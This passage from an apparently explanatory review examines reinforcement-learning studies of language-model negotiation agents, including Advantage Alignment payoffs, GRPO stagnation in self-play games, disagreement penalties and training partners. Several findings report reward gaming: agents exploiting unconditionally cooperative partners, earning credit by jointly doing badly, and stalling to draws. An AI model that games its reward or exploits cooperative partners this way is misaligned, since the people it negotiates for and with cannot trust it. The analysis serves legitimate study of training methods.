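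Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the second round, A has the losing hand and leaves all the coins to B, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is 5. Ordinary training would discourage this move. If A's advantage in the first round was 1, the credit becomes $-1 + 0.81 \times 5 = 3.05$, and training makes the move more likely. If it was −1, the credit is −5.05, and training makes the move less likely. A therefore learns to be generous to partners that have treated it well.

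The value of $\beta$ has to suit the game. If it is too small, training produces greedy agents again. If it is too large, agents can raise their credit by doing badly when their partner also does badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

Piche and colleagues also let agents play half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. These are the average payoffs per round:

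| First agent – second agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy – greedy | 82.5 – 82.5 | 27.5 – 27.5 |
| Always cooperative – greedy | 68.3 – 141.7 | 17.5 – 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment – greedy | 82.0 – 86.5 | 26.2 – 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment – always cooperative | 134.0 – 102.7 | 44.9 – 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment – itself | 109.8 – 109.8 | 41.6 – 41.6 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, and they did much better against copies of themselves than greedy agents did against their own copies. They also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, so they hadn't learned to value fair division for its own sake.

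In each of these games, two of the eight training runs behind the average ended in greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, if those two runs earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method also failed in all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, whose messages became malformed.

Piche and colleagues tested the agents further by freezing them and training new agents to maximize their own reward against them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate, because the frozen ones punished greed and forgave partners that stopped being greedy. This is good evidence that agents do better by cooperating with the frozen ones, but the pair is not quite in equilibrium, because an agent that knows which round is last can still gain by asking for everything in that round.

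### Self-play that stops learning

GRPO trains a model on differences between results, so the model stops learning when all the results are the same. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when a model trained against itself in several language games. The "impasse" in the title refers to this halt in learning, which can happen even if the agents reach agreement every time.

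Two of the games involve bargaining. In *Negotiation*, players exchange five kinds of resources, and the player with the more valuable holdings at the end wins. In *Two Dollar*, they split a fixed sum under hidden constraints, and the larger payoff wins. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If every match ends in a draw, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. The model's win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell even though rewards and game lengths in training looked healthy.

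Their remedy compares a fast and a slow running average of the rewards. If the two averages agree and nearly all matches end the same way, the method gives less credit for the common result and more for rare ones. The adjustment is larger when the signs of stagnation are stronger. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged a 32% win rate against three outside models in Negotiation, compared with 21% for the best alternative method, and 34% in Two Dollar, compared with 28%.

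The scoring turns bargaining into a contest in which one side's win is always the other's loss, so the players have no surplus to share. In Two Dollar, a player that accepts $0.90 of the $2 loses, but a player that refuses until time runs out gets a draw. An impasse therefore scores as well as an equal split, and neither player has a reason to accept less than half. A pair that always draws could even be in equilibrium, in which case Wang and colleagues' method would push it away from correct play. The higher win rates against outside models suggest that the agents had usually stopped too early, but they don't show how the agents would divide money they wanted for its own sake.

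### The price of failure, the partners and the starting point

A penalty for failing to agree makes a model more willing to accept a poor deal. Suppose a seller can take a contract worth 0.2 or hold out for one worth 0.5, at the risk of ending with no deal. If no deal scores 0, holding out gives a higher expected score when it succeeds more than 40% of the time. With Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty of −0.3, that threshold rises to 62.5%. In theory, the penalty acts like a worse disagreement point, which lowers a side's share under Nash's formula. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't vary the penalty, so they can't say how large this effect was.

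The reward must also distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, walking away and selling at a loss both scored zero for surplus. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation training and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave bad deals a negative reward, and their buyer's rate of over-budget offers fell from about 10% to 0.1%.

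Training partners determine which habits earn a reward. Tabacof and Joglekar trained an extra copy of their smallest model at ten times the usual learning rate. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from the same family as the buyers it trained against, but didn't improve against Claude Sonnet 5. In negotiations that failed, this seller kept making counteroffers without conceding anything. In Piche and colleagues' game Split No-Comm, agents trained with Advantage Alignment became greedy when they didn't also play against earlier versions of themselves, and their average payoff fell from 111 to 83.

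A strong KL penalty should keep the split close to what the starting model would have agreed to. Liu and colleagues used no such penalty, and their buyer's behaviour changed a lot during training. Piche and colleagues used a very small one, and their models still became greedy. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, the penalty discouraged the models from departing from their behaviour after imitation, so it should have preserved their larger shares, but those shares disappeared anyway. None of these comparisons isolates the penalty's effect, because the studies also differed in their models, rewards and partners.

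The size of the penalty doesn't determine how far a model moves, either. Tabacof and Joglekar kept the penalty constant, but after 56 steps their largest model had moved about 16 times as far from its starting point when they tripled the learning rate. That model still scored well with both test buyers. The small model trained at ten times the usual rate moved less but behaved much worse.

All five studies measure their main results against other models, simple programs or the largest possible payoff, not against Nash's or Rubinstein's split. Piche and colleagues come closest, because the greedy payoff they use as a reference is also the equilibrium payoff of a single round. Tabacof and Joglekar say they didn't measure how far their contracts were from Nash's solution, and that tests against frozen opponents don't measure equilibrium behaviour.
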